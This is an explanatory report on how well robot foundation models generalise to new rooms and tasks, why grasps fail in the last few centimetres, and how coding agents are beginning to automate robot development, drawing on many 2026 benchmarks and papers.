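π0.5's successor, π0.7, came out in April 2026. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested the model in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it, using sequences of three to six instructions. π0.7 followed far more of the instructions than π0.5 did. They also tested it on new tasks, and on familiar tasks with a robot that had never done them. Its success rate was often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar ones.

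One of those tests used a pair of large industrial arms for which the company had no recordings of laundry folding. The model had learned to fold on smaller, lighter arms. With the large arms, it folded T-shirts successfully 80% of the time. Ten expert operators, who had also never folded a shirt with those arms, succeeded 81% of the time. The model approached the cloth from above, while the operators who recorded the folding data on the smaller arms had often tilted the gripper, so the model was doing more than copying their movements.

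Longer new tasks were still too hard for the robot without help. It could not load a sweet potato into an air fryer when just asked to, but it could when a person talked it through each step. The researchers then used those spoken instructions to train a version that did the job alone.

Ai and colleagues admit that they cannot always tell which tasks are new to the model, because their data set is so large that it may contain a similar movement under another label. The figure of 60% to 80% therefore describes tasks for which nobody deliberately collected data, and some may have been less novel than they seemed. It also comes from robots that have grippers and either stand still or roll, so it may not apply to a humanoid that has to keep its balance.

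Physical Intelligence still expects customers to do some training. In October 2026 it began offering its latest models to outside developers, who can upload their own data and adapt the models to their robots, according to its website.

### Has the gap narrowed?

It has narrowed, though some of the progress came before Wang's speech. The table shows percentage success rates on the altered tasks of *LIBERO-Plus*. It includes two world-action models, which predict future images and the robot's movements together. The first three rows come from *Faster-WAM* (2026) and the last from *ΔWAM* (2026). The final column covers all seven kinds of change.

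| Model | Type | Moved camera | New starting posture | New lighting | New background | All changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | VLA | 13.8 | 6.0 | 85.0 | 81.4 | 53.6 |
| π0.5 | VLA | 75.4 | 77.5 | 96.9 | 94.6 | 85.7 |
| LingBot-VA | World-action model | 40.9 | 83.0 | 82.3 | 53.1 | 69.5 |
| ΔWAM | World-action model | 60.9 | 96.2 | 86.8 | 94.1 | 87.8 |

The big improvement was from π0 (2024) to π0.5 (April 2025). The best overall result in the table, from October 2026, is only two points higher than π0.5's. Even so, failing on one altered task in eight is much better than failing on nearly half. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a similar pattern for another model, ABot-M0, which scored 97% on the standard tasks and 80% across about 10,000 altered versions without extra training.

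Models score lower on harder tests, so a good score on one set of altered tasks doesn't guarantee a good score on another. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, all 17 models lost between 25 and 42 percentage points when something changed before the task, and the best succeeded 71% of the time. π0.5 succeeded in only 8% of the benchmark's camera tests, compared with 75% of those in *LIBERO-Plus*, though the two benchmarks move the camera in different ways and may have used different versions of the model.

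Combined changes were worse still. Five models each succeeded at least 70% of the time, after rounding to the nearest point, with any one of four changes, but only 9% to 13% of the time with certain pairs of them. These figures may exaggerate the problem, because the test has eight tasks and scores near one in eight suggest that most tasks became nearly impossible for every model while one stayed easy. But a real home differs from the training rooms in many ways at once, so the result is worrying even if the exact figures are unreliable.

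*X2Real* (2026), another simulated benchmark, also found that all four models it tested did worse in randomised conditions. One model's success rate fell from 54% to 34%. Its score for partial progress fell less, from 67 to 57, so the robot had often completed part of the task when it failed.

General AI models with no special training in robotics produced surprising results in 2026. In September, the Galbot team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) described simulated trials in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used camera images to write a robot arm's movement commands itself. On ten tasks for which nobody had supplied training data, mostly picking up and placing objects, it succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts, compared with 18 for π0.5.

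A general model can locate the object from the current image and has never learned to expect one particular table or camera, which would explain why its performance drops less when the scene changes. *Auriga Technical Report* (2026) gives a direct comparison from November. When the researchers randomised the scene on twelve tasks, models trained on robot recordings lost up to 33.9%, while Auriga, a software agent that runs on GPT-6 Astra, fell from 52% to 46%. Auriga also completed 73% of tasks in simulated kitchens it had not seen. Another agent with no robot training, in *OpenRUA* (2026), scored 87% on *LIBERO-PRO*, the benchmark on which earlier VLAs' scores had dropped sharply.

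General models do much better on some tasks than others, however. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a benchmark of two-armed tasks. GPT-6 Astra averaged 22%, compared with 19% for the best publicly available robot model. It succeeded 60% of the time at pushing a T-shaped block, where no robot model exceeded 1%, but it never completed a mahjong task that one of those models completed 90% of the time. It also did worse than the top robot model on tasks that needed memory, precision or many steps.

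The Galbot researchers therefore combined the two kinds of model, with π0.5 proposing movements and GPT-6 Astra approving or correcting them. On ten RoboDojo tasks, the pair succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 26% for GPT-6 Astra alone. About 86% of the movements came from π0.5.

Speed is the main obstacle to using this on real robots. In one of Galbot's tests, half a minute of simulated walking required 250 calls to GPT-6 Astra at about 40 seconds each, or nearly three hours of computing. The simulator paused during each call, which a real robot can't do in the middle of a step. On the ten RoboDojo tasks, GPT-6 Astra working alone used about 23 million tokens (the units of text that such models process) per attempt.

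In August 2026, Wang was right about models that learn in one setting, including many that companies were still installing. He was too pessimistic if he meant that any change of room must ruin a robot's performance, since π0.5 had already done a few household jobs in new homes. The general models' results came out after his speech, and they make his more optimistic forecast in October easier to understand. The best models still score perhaps 10 to 30 points lower on unfamiliar tasks than on familiar ones, and the drop is much larger when the camera moves or several things change at once.

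### Which data would help most?

Wang's approach combines a large amount of data from people or the internet with a smaller amount of real-robot data. He called both essential, but said there may need to be more human data, or it may matter more. Unitree collects data itself and with outside companies, for its own models and for other users.

Results with π0.5 broadly support this recipe. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than wheeled robots doing housework, but many of those were recordings from other robots. When Black and colleagues left out the other robots' recordings, performance fell significantly. When they left out the web data, performance on the household jobs hardly changed, although the robot became much worse at picking out kinds of objects it had never handled. Pictures from the web seem to help a model recognise an object such as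 a colander, but the model learns how to pick it up from robot recordings.

That doesn't refute Wang's preference for human data, because the web data consisted mainly of captions, questions about images and object locations, not people at work. Physical Intelligence did add video of people doing tasks when it trained π0.7, and the air-fryer test suggests that this may have helped. The company had no robot recordings of the task, but similar appliances appeared in its human video and in data sets from elsewhere. Human video is inexpensive and shows an enormous range of homes, but it shows a hand, so the model still has to learn which motor commands would make a gripper do the same.

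The variety of the training data seems to matter more than the amount. The experiment with 3 to 104 locations shows this for places, and Ai and colleagues found the same for tasks. They trained one model without the most varied fifth of their robot data and another without a random fifth, and the first did much worse on new tasks.

This is a problem for some of the data factories that buy humanoids. A hall with a hundred identical tables produces a hundred times as many recordings as one table, but few new settings. A model would probably learn more from the same robots in a hundred different homes, though each hour of recording would cost more.

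A few well-chosen training recordings can help a robot handle changed conditions. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* gave π0.5 ten extra recordings for each of eight tasks, made under altered conditions. On other tasks with similar alterations, its average success rate rose from 48% to 70%. The rate rose from 20% to 96% when an obstacle was in the arm's path, but reached only 21% when the camera was moved. Extra recordings may therefore be a poor remedy for camera changes, which could require a model that represents space differently.

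Failed attempts can also be useful for training. Physical Intelligence labelled each recording for π0.7 with its speed, a quality score from one to five and any mistakes. When the robot is working, it is asked for fast, high-quality movements without mistakes. The model kept improving as the company added lower-quality data with these labels, but more data without them could make it worse because it learned good and bad habits together.

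### Would world models help more?

Wang prefers world models, which can train on more video and may also transfer better to new rooms. To predict what will happen next, a model has to learn how cups slide and doors swing. That knowledge should carry over to a new kitchen better than a learned movement, such as moving the hand 40 centimetres forward.

According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey from November, such predictions can guide a robot's next movement, help it plan, produce artificial training data, and let engineers evaluate the robot without running it.

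So far, the evidence doesn't show that world models generalise better. *OpenWAM* (2026) compared world-action models with VLAs across several benchmarks and found no large difference overall. The world-action models did better in familiar conditions and the VLAs did better in unfamiliar ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if world models generalised better. Enough varied training data could make up for either weakness.

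The results of *LIBERO-Pro2.0* are also close. When conditions changed before the task, its three world-action models lost an average of 33 points and its twelve VLAs lost 32. When conditions changed during the task, the world-action models lost 23 points and the VLAs lost 27. LingBot-VA accounts for most of the world-action models' advantage there, and three models are too few to show whether such models generally cope better with change than VLAs.

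World-action models may have benefits that success rates don't measure. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) found that they often made more progress with the target object and disturbed the objects around it less. But the study compared existing models that differed in many ways, so it couldn't show that prediction was the cause.

Combining a VLA with a world model looks more promising than using either alone. π0.7 uses a VLA to control the robot, and a small world model can give the VLA a picture of how the scene should look a few seconds later. The robot needed these pictures to move food from a microwave to a fridge, because all its training recordings showed food going from the fridge to the microwave.

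### Unitree's own models

Unitree has also used both approaches, despite Wang's low opinion of VLAs in 2025. The first of the recent releases in its UnifoLM family of models, *UnifoLM-WMA-0* (2025), appeared that September and follows his preference. Its world model can act as a simulator that generates artificial training data, and it can predict the results of a robot's actions to improve the robot's decisions.

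In January 2026 Unitree released a vision-language-action (VLA) model. *UnifoLM-VLA-0* (2026) reports that this single model completed twelve categories of handling task on real robots. Unitree had given it extra training to connect instructions with positions in space, an area where moving the cameras or objects causes many problems.

Another model, UnifoLM OminiA, combines hearing, vision, reasoning and movement for the G1 humanoid. Humanoid.guide's *Welcome, UnifoLM OminiA!* lists tidying a room and recognising packs of medicine among its uses, which closely match the demonstrations in Wang's speech.

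In September 2026, a few weeks after that speech, Unitree published UnifoLM-WLA-1.0, a single model that controls both work at a table and tasks that move the whole robot. According to 证券时报's *股价反弹超70%，宇树科技，上市后首份业绩出炉* (2026), it can generalise across tasks and different hands or grippers. In its announcement, which Acento reposted, Unitree also claims the best results of any open-source model on several benchmarks. 0dev's *Unitree Robotics Open-Sources UnifoLM-WLA-1.0 Humanoid Robot Foundation Model* puts the number of tasks at 64, but 0dev is a minor website.

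The move from twelve categories of task to a model that also walks is real progress towards a general robot. It doesn't resolve Wang's own complaint, because a model can learn 64 tasks in one laboratory and fail at all of them next door. Generalising to a new gripper is useful to a company that sells many kinds of robot, but customers are more likely to need a robot that works in an unfamiliar kitchen. In October, Unitree warned investors that the step from laboratory demonstrations to large-scale use still faced problems with perception, stable movement and gathering data.

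The announcement gives no success rate for unfamiliar rooms. Unitree has released the model in full, so other laboratories can measure this rate by running the model on a G1 in a room Unitree has never recorded.

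## Why do robots miss in the last few centimetres?

To pick up a cup, a robot has to measure where the cup is, work out where its own hand is and bring the two together. Each step can be off by several millimetres. Wang blames these errors, along with poor touch feedback, for failures at the end of a movement, and measurements on real robots, including Unitree's G1, support his explanation. In 2025 and 2026 researchers reduced these failures with touch sensors, practice and faster correction. Wang goes too far when he suggests that the same errors explain why robots generalise badly. Robot models also fail in unfamiliar scenes in simulation, where the arm has no loose gears or bending joints.

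### Wang's diagnosis

In the transcript from 网易智能, Wang describes a robot that has almost grasped an object but fails in the last few centimetres because it can't use touch or correct the small remaining error.

He called poor generalisation the biggest bottleneck in the field, then said the same of poor alignment between model and robot. He connected the two by saying that robots lose some accuracy with every input and output, which makes them generalise less well. On 9 September he went further, saying that the error in the last few centimetres or millimetres is what holds generalisation back, according to China Youth Daily.

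Gao Jiyang, who runs the robot company Galaxea, described similar symptoms at the Beijing forum. 吴 and colleagues report him as saying that robots can now work reliably to the nearest centimetre but not the nearest millimetre.

How much a small miss matters depends on the job. A robot folding a towel can be a centimetre out without spoiling the result, but one plugging in a network cable can't. A robot doing a backflip has to land safely, but not on an exact spot.

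### From the camera to the fingertip

To guide the hand to a cup 60 centimetres from the robot's camera, the software must convert the cup's position in the image into a position for the hand. That requires knowing exactly where the camera sits on the body, and the design drawings are not accurate enough. *OmniCalib* (2026) reports measurements of a humanoid whose chest camera was 9.8 millimetres and 0.93 degrees off from its placement in the drawings. One wrist camera was off by more than 10 millimetres.

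*RoboCulture* (2025), a paper on a laboratory robot, shows that a shift in the camera adds a constant error, while a tilt adds an error that grows in proportion to the distance. At 60 centimetres, a tilt of 0.93 degrees moves the robot's estimate of the cup's position by another 9.7 millimetres. If both errors point the same way, the robot reaches almost two centimetres to one side of the cup. Careful calibration can make the total error much smaller. The method in *3D Hand-Eye Calibration for Collaborative Robot Arm* (2025) left average errors of 1.3 millimetres and 0.39 degrees, which would put the estimate at most about 5 millimetres off at the same distance.

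The camera also has to measure depth. *PlaneHEC* (2025) reports that its depth camera is accurate to about 10 millimetres at distances of 30 to 80 centimetres, and its calibration to 3.35 millimetres. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so together these come to about 10.5 millimetres. Perfect calibration would reduce that only to 10, so an engineer would gain more by buying a better camera or moving it closer.

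The robot then has to work out where its own hand is. It calculates this from its joint angles as if its limbs were rigid and its gears had no play, but real limbs bend under load. *Robotic Calibration Based on Haptic Feedback Improves Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2025) cites earlier work in which a model of this flexibility cut the position error of a humanoid's upper body from 21 millimetres to 3. In *HERO* (2026), Dong, Li and colleagues found that the calculated hand position on an unmodified G1 was off by 13 millimetres.

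Balancing makes it harder for a humanoid to reach accurately. When it leans towards a table, its waist and legs shift to keep it upright, which also moves its camera and shoulder. A long reach can also take the object out of the camera's view, so the robot can't rely on the camera to guide its hand all the way there.

Delay adds another error if the object is moving, because a VLA acts on an image that is slightly out of date. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures the average age of the image when the robot acts on it. If the robot carries out H movements from each plan and computing the plan takes as long as L movements, the average age is (H − 1)/2 + L movements. With five movements of 50 milliseconds each and 100 milliseconds of computing, the average age is four movements, or 200 milliseconds. An object travelling at 10 centimetres a second moves two centimetres in that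 time.

In their simulations, with objects moving at that speed, a computing delay of 100 milliseconds cut success from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task and from 86.5% to 74.0% on another. Outdated images did the most harm in tasks that needed precision. If nothing moves, delay only makes the robot slower, but a humanoid that sways can move relative to a stationary cup.

The final errors arise when the hand touches the object. Fingers flex, objects turn in the grip, and the hand blocks the camera's view of them. One task in *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) was to drive a small screw with an electric screwdriver, which required sub-millimetre accuracy. The tip was 10 centimetres from the robot's grip, so a one-degree rotation in the hand would move it by 1.7 millimetres.

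According to *TacMamba* (2026), robots can also miss sudden, tiny slips when touch readings go straight into a VLA, because the VLA can sample them only as fast as it runs. *TacMamba* reads the sensor separately, 100 times a second.

*Optimization of sim-to-real transfer in the humanoid robot NICO* (Gavura and Farkaš, 2026) describes much the same failure that Wang saw. The robot's hand often came close to the object, but the remaining error was usually too large for a stable grasp.

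### What a few millimetres cost

A simple calculation shows why a small change in accuracy matters so much. Suppose that a grasp succeeds if the hand is no more than 10 millimetres off, in either direction, along one axis. Suppose also that the errors follow a normal distribution centred on the target, with standard deviation σ. The probability of success is then

p = P(|error| ≤ 10 mm) = erf(10 / (σ√2)),

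where erf is the error function, a standard function for normal probabilities. The chance of ten successes in a row is p¹⁰. If the robot can try once more after each miss, the chance of getting hold of an object rises to 1 − (1 − p)².

| Standard deviation of the error | One grasp | Ten in a row | Ten in a row, with one retry each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 95% | 63% | 98% |
| 10 mm | 68% | 2% | 35% |

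Doubling the error makes a single grasp somewhat less reliable, but it makes a job with ten grasps almost impossible, and clearing a dinner table takes more than ten.

The last column shows how much a robot gains by noticing a miss and trying again. Its figures hold only if the first attempt doesn't knock the cup over and the second error is independent of the first. Calibration errors aren't independent, because they are the same every time. If the hand lands 10 millimetres to the left on average, with a standard deviation of 5, a single grasp succeeds only half the time, and trying again doesn't remove the offset.

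How much error a robot can tolerate varies widely between tasks. In *Eye-in-Finger* (2025), researchers deliberately miscalibrated a robot that handled LEGO bricks. Without visual feedback, its success rate dropped sharply once the error passed 0.8 millimetres. By contrast, Dong and colleagues' G1 could pick up cans, apples and bottles with an average hand error of 2.4 centimetres.

Dong and colleagues' experiment is the best direct evidence for Wang's diagnosis because it used Unitree's own robot and compared different ways of controlling the arm. Large vision models found the object and chose a grasp, and a controller then had to move the hand there. SONIC, a leading existing controller, left the hand an average of 13.4 centimetres from its target. On a table of normal height, SONIC succeeded in 4 of 30 grasps, while Dong and colleagues' controller succeeded in 27.

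Most of the improvements corrected for physical error. The researchers recorded the G1 for three hours with a motion-capture system, which tracks markers on the body to within 1.5 millimetres, and trained a small network to predict how far the calculated hand position was from the true one. Another network estimated how far the body had shifted since the robot planned its reach. The robot also made a new plan every six seconds and adjusted its target to cancel any steady offset.

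A G1 can do even better at a task that engineers have prepared. In *A Rapid Deployment Pipeline for Autonomous Humanoid Grasping Based on Foundation Models* (2026), one grasped a drink bottle at every position tested. Its estimates of the still bottle's position varied by only about one millimetre. Estimates that consistent can still be wrong, but the grasps show that the G1's hardware is good enough for this job.

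### How small errors grow

The calculation treats each grasp as a separate event. But within a single reach, one error can lead to another, as when a VLA drifts away from the positions in its training recordings. Researchers call training on such recordings imitation learning, and the drift compounding error. The problem has been known since imitation learning began in 1988, according to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025).

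A simplified model shows what decides the outcome. Let eₜ be the hand's error at step t, and suppose that

eₜ₊₁ = a·eₜ + d,

where d is the new error at each step and a is the share of the old error that carries over. Take d as 0.1 millimetres. If a is 0.9, so that the robot removes a tenth of its old error at every step, the total never exceeds 1 millimetre. If a is 1.1, it reaches 116 millimetres after 50 steps, which is one second for a robot that moves 50 times a second. The new error is the same in both cases, and the only difference is whether the robot corrects the old one.

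Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that a robot that learns only from an expert's recordings can make errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. This can happen even in systems that ought to be easy to control because disturbances die away by themselves. The result holds for any training method if the robot's learned movements change smoothly with the situation and contain little or no randomness.

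The proof uses two imaginary machines that need opposite corrections. An expert who stays on course gives the learner too little information to tell which machine it is controlling, so a learner that copies the expert closely will destabilise one of them.

Some common techniques avoid this result. A robot can commit to several movements at once (action chunking) or use a diffusion model, which produces movements by gradually refining random noise. Operators can also record a wider range of situations, including ones slightly off course. But Simchowitz and colleagues proved that if the system is already unstable, no method that only studies an expert's recordings can avoid exponential growth in error. A humanoid on two legs falls over without constant correction, and Dong and colleagues instead trained their controller by trial and error in simulation.

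A drawback of action chunking is that the robot doesn't use new images while it carries out a chunk. The model in *RL Token* plans one second of movement, and the robot typically carries out the first 0.4 seconds before the model uses a new image, which is long enough for a cable to catch on the edge of its socket.

### Are language models different?

Wang said language models don't have this problem because their inputs and outputs are lossless. He is right about the text itself, since a computer stores the word "cup" exactly, whether a model reads or writes it. But when a robot's model outputs "forward 40 millimetres", the hand may move 39 or 42.

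His view also has some theoretical support. According to Simchowitz and colleagues, when a system imitates continuous movements, its errors compound exponentially with the length of the task in the worst case. When it imitates discrete choices, such as words or chess moves, they compound at most polynomially. A learner can match a discrete choice exactly but only approximate a continuous movement.

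But exact storage doesn't make an answer correct, and a language model's mistakes also build up. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then asked them to keep a running total as the words came in. Almost every model got the first step right. Within 15 turns, even the best of them had the correct total less than half the time.

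The language models also became less accurate over the course of a task. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers earlier in the conversation, the models made more mistakes later, much as a robot does worse once its arm has drifted. Models that reason before they answer did not have this problem, and one of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

Errors compound in the same way whether a system is generating words or grasping objects. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the system has an even chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps without a mistake, which is about 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%. A robot that is nearly reliable enough may therefore become useful quite suddenly, which supports Wang's optimism more strongly than his comparison does.

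Robots have an advantage over language models, because each new camera image lets them check their work. A language model that only rereads its own reasoning doesn't reliably improve it and can make it worse, according to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of AI agents. However, a robot can't undo a mistake like breaking an egg the way a writer can delete a wrong word.

Wang also said that multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, avoid the problem. That claim is harder to defend, because a photograph leaves out depth and everything hidden from view, whether a chatbot or a robot receives it. The missing information matters less for a chatbot because describing a cup doesn't require knowing its position to the millimetre.

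### Brooks's objection

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and the Baxter factory robot, thinks the problem starts with the training data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, he argued that humanoids will not become dexterous by learning from video alone. He criticised Tesla and Figure, which had both announced plans to train robots on video of people doing everyday tasks.

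Brooks argues that speech recognition, image labelling and language models all learned from enormous data sets, but only after engineers had put the data into a suitable form. Telephone engineers had spent decades working out which parts of a sound a listener needs, and writing had already divided language into symbols. No comparable technology exists for recording touch, sending it elsewhere and playing it back, so a company that films hands collects plenty of data but none about what the hands feel.

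Brooks argues that touch is essential to dexterity. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. He describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

The experiment also shows the limits of his case, because the woman still lit the match, using her eyes, the feeling in the rest of her hand and the sense of force in her muscles. A robot that took 28 seconds to do a seven-second job might be useless in a factory but acceptable in a home.

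Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who guessed from watching videos that robots trained on demonstrations were accurate to about 1 to 3 centimetres, which is enough for folding towels. Brooks concluded that profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. He has a commercial interest, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, but his argument doesn't depend on it.

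The disagreement is about whether a robot can make up for missing touch data, either by working out contact forces from what it sees or by learning them through practice. If it can, companies can train mostly on cheap video and add a little touch data at the end. If it can't, robots trained on their vast video collections will reach for objects well but handle them badly.

### Touch, practice and faster correction

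Adding touch helps, but only if engineers do it in the right way. *T-Rex* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested robot hands on twelve delicate tasks, including moving an egg, opening a lock and screwing in a light bulb, and gave partial credit for unfinished attempts. Simply feeding touch readings into π0.5 lowered its average score from 17% to 6%.

Unitree's own model handles touch separately. A slow network plans 16 movements from the camera images, and a faster one revises the plan at four points using new touch readings. The model scored 65%, compared with 35% for the best existing model, which didn't use touch. In a comparison on six of the tasks, removing touch from Unitree's model cut its score from 65% to 42%. Keeping touch but removing the frequent revisions cut it only to 60%, so in this case having touch readings mattered more than revising the plan often.

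These results support half of Brooks's argument. Touch made a large difference, but so did video. Niu and colleagues first trained the model on 22,889 hours of video of people using their hands, with no touch data, and then needed only 100 hours of robot recordings with touch. Without the human video, the score on the six tasks fell to 34%.

Companies have also started to collect the missing touch data. The Chinese firm Qianjue says it has recorded 1,000 hours of touch, force and video with wearable devices, according to LeiTech (2026). But there is still no standard device for recording touch. Niu and colleagues report that sensors distort, calibration varies between devices and the palm still lacks dense sensing. A recording made with one hand may therefore be misleading when used for another.

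Practice can replace some of the missing data. In *RL Token*, researchers at Physical Intelligence used reinforcement learning to improve the hardest part of four tasks. They kept the large model fixed and trained a small network to adjust the large model's movements, using repeated attempts that a person marked as successes or failures. The robot had cameras and joint sensors but no touch sensors. After 15 minutes to 5 hours of practice data, depending on the task, it did the hardest part up to three times as fast, and its success rate at driving a screw rose from 20% to 65%.

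Practice also taught the robot something nobody had shown it. Before, it would approach a network socket, back away, adjust and try again. Afterwards, it pushed the plug in smoothly, and if the plug caught, it pressed and wiggled it. Half of its attempts were faster than the human operators' fastest demonstration. This is strong evidence that precise work doesn't always need touch sensors, though the robot had to practise each task separately and a person had to supervise.

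Robots can also get this practice in simulation. *InsertAnything* (2026) used simulated force readings to train a robot to put a six-sided peg into a hole. Without further training, the robot succeeded 95% of the time on eight real insertion tasks it had never seen. The method worked with gaps as small as 0.02 millimetres. Inserting a part is a narrow skill, but factories need it constantly, and this robot learned it without any recordings of human touch.

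*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) comes closest to Wang's idea of alignment. Its model plans in images of what should happen, but the results of its movements don't always match those images. The researchers used feedback from a world model to train the movements to match the plan. Average success on four real tasks rose from 43% to 75%, compared with 61% for π0.5.

Faster correction also helps. Running a whole VLA again for every small adjustment takes too long, so the method in *Catch Me If You Can* (2026) repeats only the last stage of the VLA's calculation with new sensor readings. On real robots, this raised the average success rate from 53% to 73%. In *Eye-in-Finger*, a fingertip camera kept the success rate with LEGO bricks at 100% despite calibration errors of up to 2 millimetres, more than twice the error the robot could tolerate without the camera.

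Gao told the Beijing forum that a few dozen robots practising together could improve accuracy from centimetres to millimetres and raise success to 99.9%. The published results point in that direction, but success rates on difficult jobs are still far below 99.9%. Even with touch, Niu and colleagues' model scored only 35% on the light bulb.

### Is this why robots fail in new rooms?

Wang's claim that small errors hold back generalisation is plausible. Dong and colleagues point out that a model trained by imitation can learn to compensate for an inaccurate arm. If the arm always lands a centimetre too far left in the training room, the model learns to aim a centimetre to the right. But the arm may bend differently over a lower table, and the old correction may then be wrong. Gavura and Farkaš saw something similar in the NICO robot, where their learned correction carried over to only one region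 outside the area they had calibrated.

This would explain why success can approach 100% in a familiar room and drop elsewhere. Physical errors such as loose joints can't explain the drop on their own, because the robot has the same joints in both places.

The simulated experiments are strong evidence against small errors being the main cause. A simulated arm has no worn gears or slipping camera mount, yet models still failed when researchers moved the camera or changed the arm's starting posture. The model that picked up soup when asked for salad dressing reached accurately for the wrong object, so a better sense of touch wouldn't have helped.

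Robots can also lack precision on familiar tasks. After training on demonstrations of a screw-driving task, Physical Intelligence's model still succeeded at it only 20% of the time. Practice then improved its performance on that task, but the researchers didn't test whether it also helped the robot in an unfamiliar workshop.

The two problems are therefore separate, although they make each other worse, and which one matters more depends on the robot. A VLA trained in a few rooms may choose the wrong movement before precision becomes an issue. Dong and colleagues' G1 used large vision models that could already recognise objects such as apples, and its main difficulty was getting its hand to them. With the better controller, it succeeded in 22 of 30 attempts across ten new everyday scenes.

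As general AI models get better at working out what to do in an unfamiliar room, more of the remaining failures should come from the last few centimetres. Wang's diagnosis may then become more accurate than when he made it. But those models are still slow. GPT-6 Astra's 40-second pauses are far too long to save a slipping cup, which hits the floor in less than half a second.

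## Can AI take over the work of developing robots?

AI can already do much of this work when the task is narrow and people have prepared the test. In 2026, coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct programs) trained real robots to insert pins and cut cable ties after people helped set up the experiments. Testing is the main limit, because confirming a small improvement takes hundreds of attempts on physical machines, and AI systems that judge the results often get them wrong. Unitree plans to build a system of this kind, the self-evolution loop, but has published no results from it.

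### How the loop would work

Unitree's name for the system is "physical AI robot self-evolution V1.0". Wang first presented it on listing day and calls it early-stage research. In 雷峰网's transcript, he describes these steps:

1. People set rules and constraints, pass on their experience and supply software tools.
2. A leading general AI model searches the internet for new papers and the best open-source code.
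3. Working as a coding agent, the model writes control code for the robot.
4. The code runs in simulation, where a virtual robot trains and the system checks the result.
5. A real robot then tries out what the virtual one has learned.
6. AI models and people score the attempt, and the scores go back to the coding agent for the next round.

On 9 September Wang said that developers still relied largely on people to write programs and functions, according to China Youth Daily. He wanted to test versions in batches on real robots, keep the versions that did well and eventually train thousands of humanoids together.

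Wang expects the loop to get faster. The general models that drive it improve every month, and the loop should improve with them. It can use more varied data than engineers could process by hand, including recordings of people and of robots. More robots in use will return more test results. The system also keeps each skill it develops, so its progress accumulates from day to day.

The point about general models is the safest, since AI companies will keep improving them whatever Unitree does. But rival robot makers can use the same models, so this gives Unitree no lead. Unitree has a clearer advantage in the number of robots it has built. In October, Wang said the company had built between 10,000 and 20,000 G1s, according to 企业家杂志's *宇树王兴兴：物理AI会在未来两三年突破* (2026). Most of Unitree's robots go to customers, though, and a university may not want to send its recordings to Unitree.

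### Language models that wrote the reward

Parts of the loop are several years old. In reinforcement learning, a piece of code called the reward function calculates the points that guide a robot's practice. This code is awkward to write because a walking robot that earns points only for speed, for example, may learn to throw itself forward. An engineer has to add terms for balance and smooth movement, then adjust how much each one counts.

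Eureka, published in 2024, used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write several reward functions from the simulator's source code and a description of the task. After a virtual robot had trained with them, GPT-4 revised the best ones using a written summary of the training statistics. Eureka's reward functions beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, according to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning.

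A successor, DrEureka, addressed the move from simulation to real robots. Engineers often vary the physics in a simulator, such as an object's weight, so that the robot doesn't learn to depend on one exact value. DrEureka had a language model choose how widely to vary these settings. Robots trained this way could walk in the real world without further practice.

*Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) points out that every new reward function needs a full training run before anyone knows whether it is good. Even in simulation, training cost more than writing the code for Eurekaverse, a later system that writes whole practice environments. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) puts a full Eurekaverse run at about 15 US dollars of language-model use and 24 hours on eight graphics processors.

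### A robot dog and a beach ball

Programming a robot also involves a lot of ordinary engineering, such as connecting to its cameras. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an experiment testing whether its Claude models could help with such work. The company randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and asked each to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. The dog was a Unitree Go2, according to RoboHorizon's *Anthropic's Claude AI Teaches a Robot Dog New Tricks* (2025). The team with access to Claude took about half as long as the other.

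In *Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), the company later repeated most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 in place of the human programmers. A researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the model averaged 9 minutes and 35 seconds over three trials, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. During the first experiment, in August 2025, the best Claude model available could not connect to the robot on its own.

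The comparison favors the model because the people were beginners. An engineer at Unitree would find the camera feed in less than an hour. The experiment also did not involve developing the difficult low-level control that keeps a robot on its feet, because the dog came with it.

Opus 4.7 also failed to fetch the ball. It moved the dog behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but could not control it well enough to bring it back. The difficulty again came at the moment of contact, where Wang says robots go wrong. A colleague with more robotics experience did program the whole task.

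### Coding agents in charge of real robots

The published system closest to Unitree's plan is *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), from Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley. It has eight stations, each with a two-armed robot, a computer and a coding agent. The agents revise their code after watching real robots attempt a task. Earlier systems such as Eureka made their revisions in simulation and used real robots only at the end, if at all.

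People and agents first build the experiment together. They set limits on where the robot may move, and write one program that recognises success and another that puts the objects back for the next attempt. A person supplies a few minutes of video showing successes and failures, and comments on the agents' drafts. After that the agents work alone. They read research papers, change the training code, run the robot, study the recordings and copy good ideas from one another's code.

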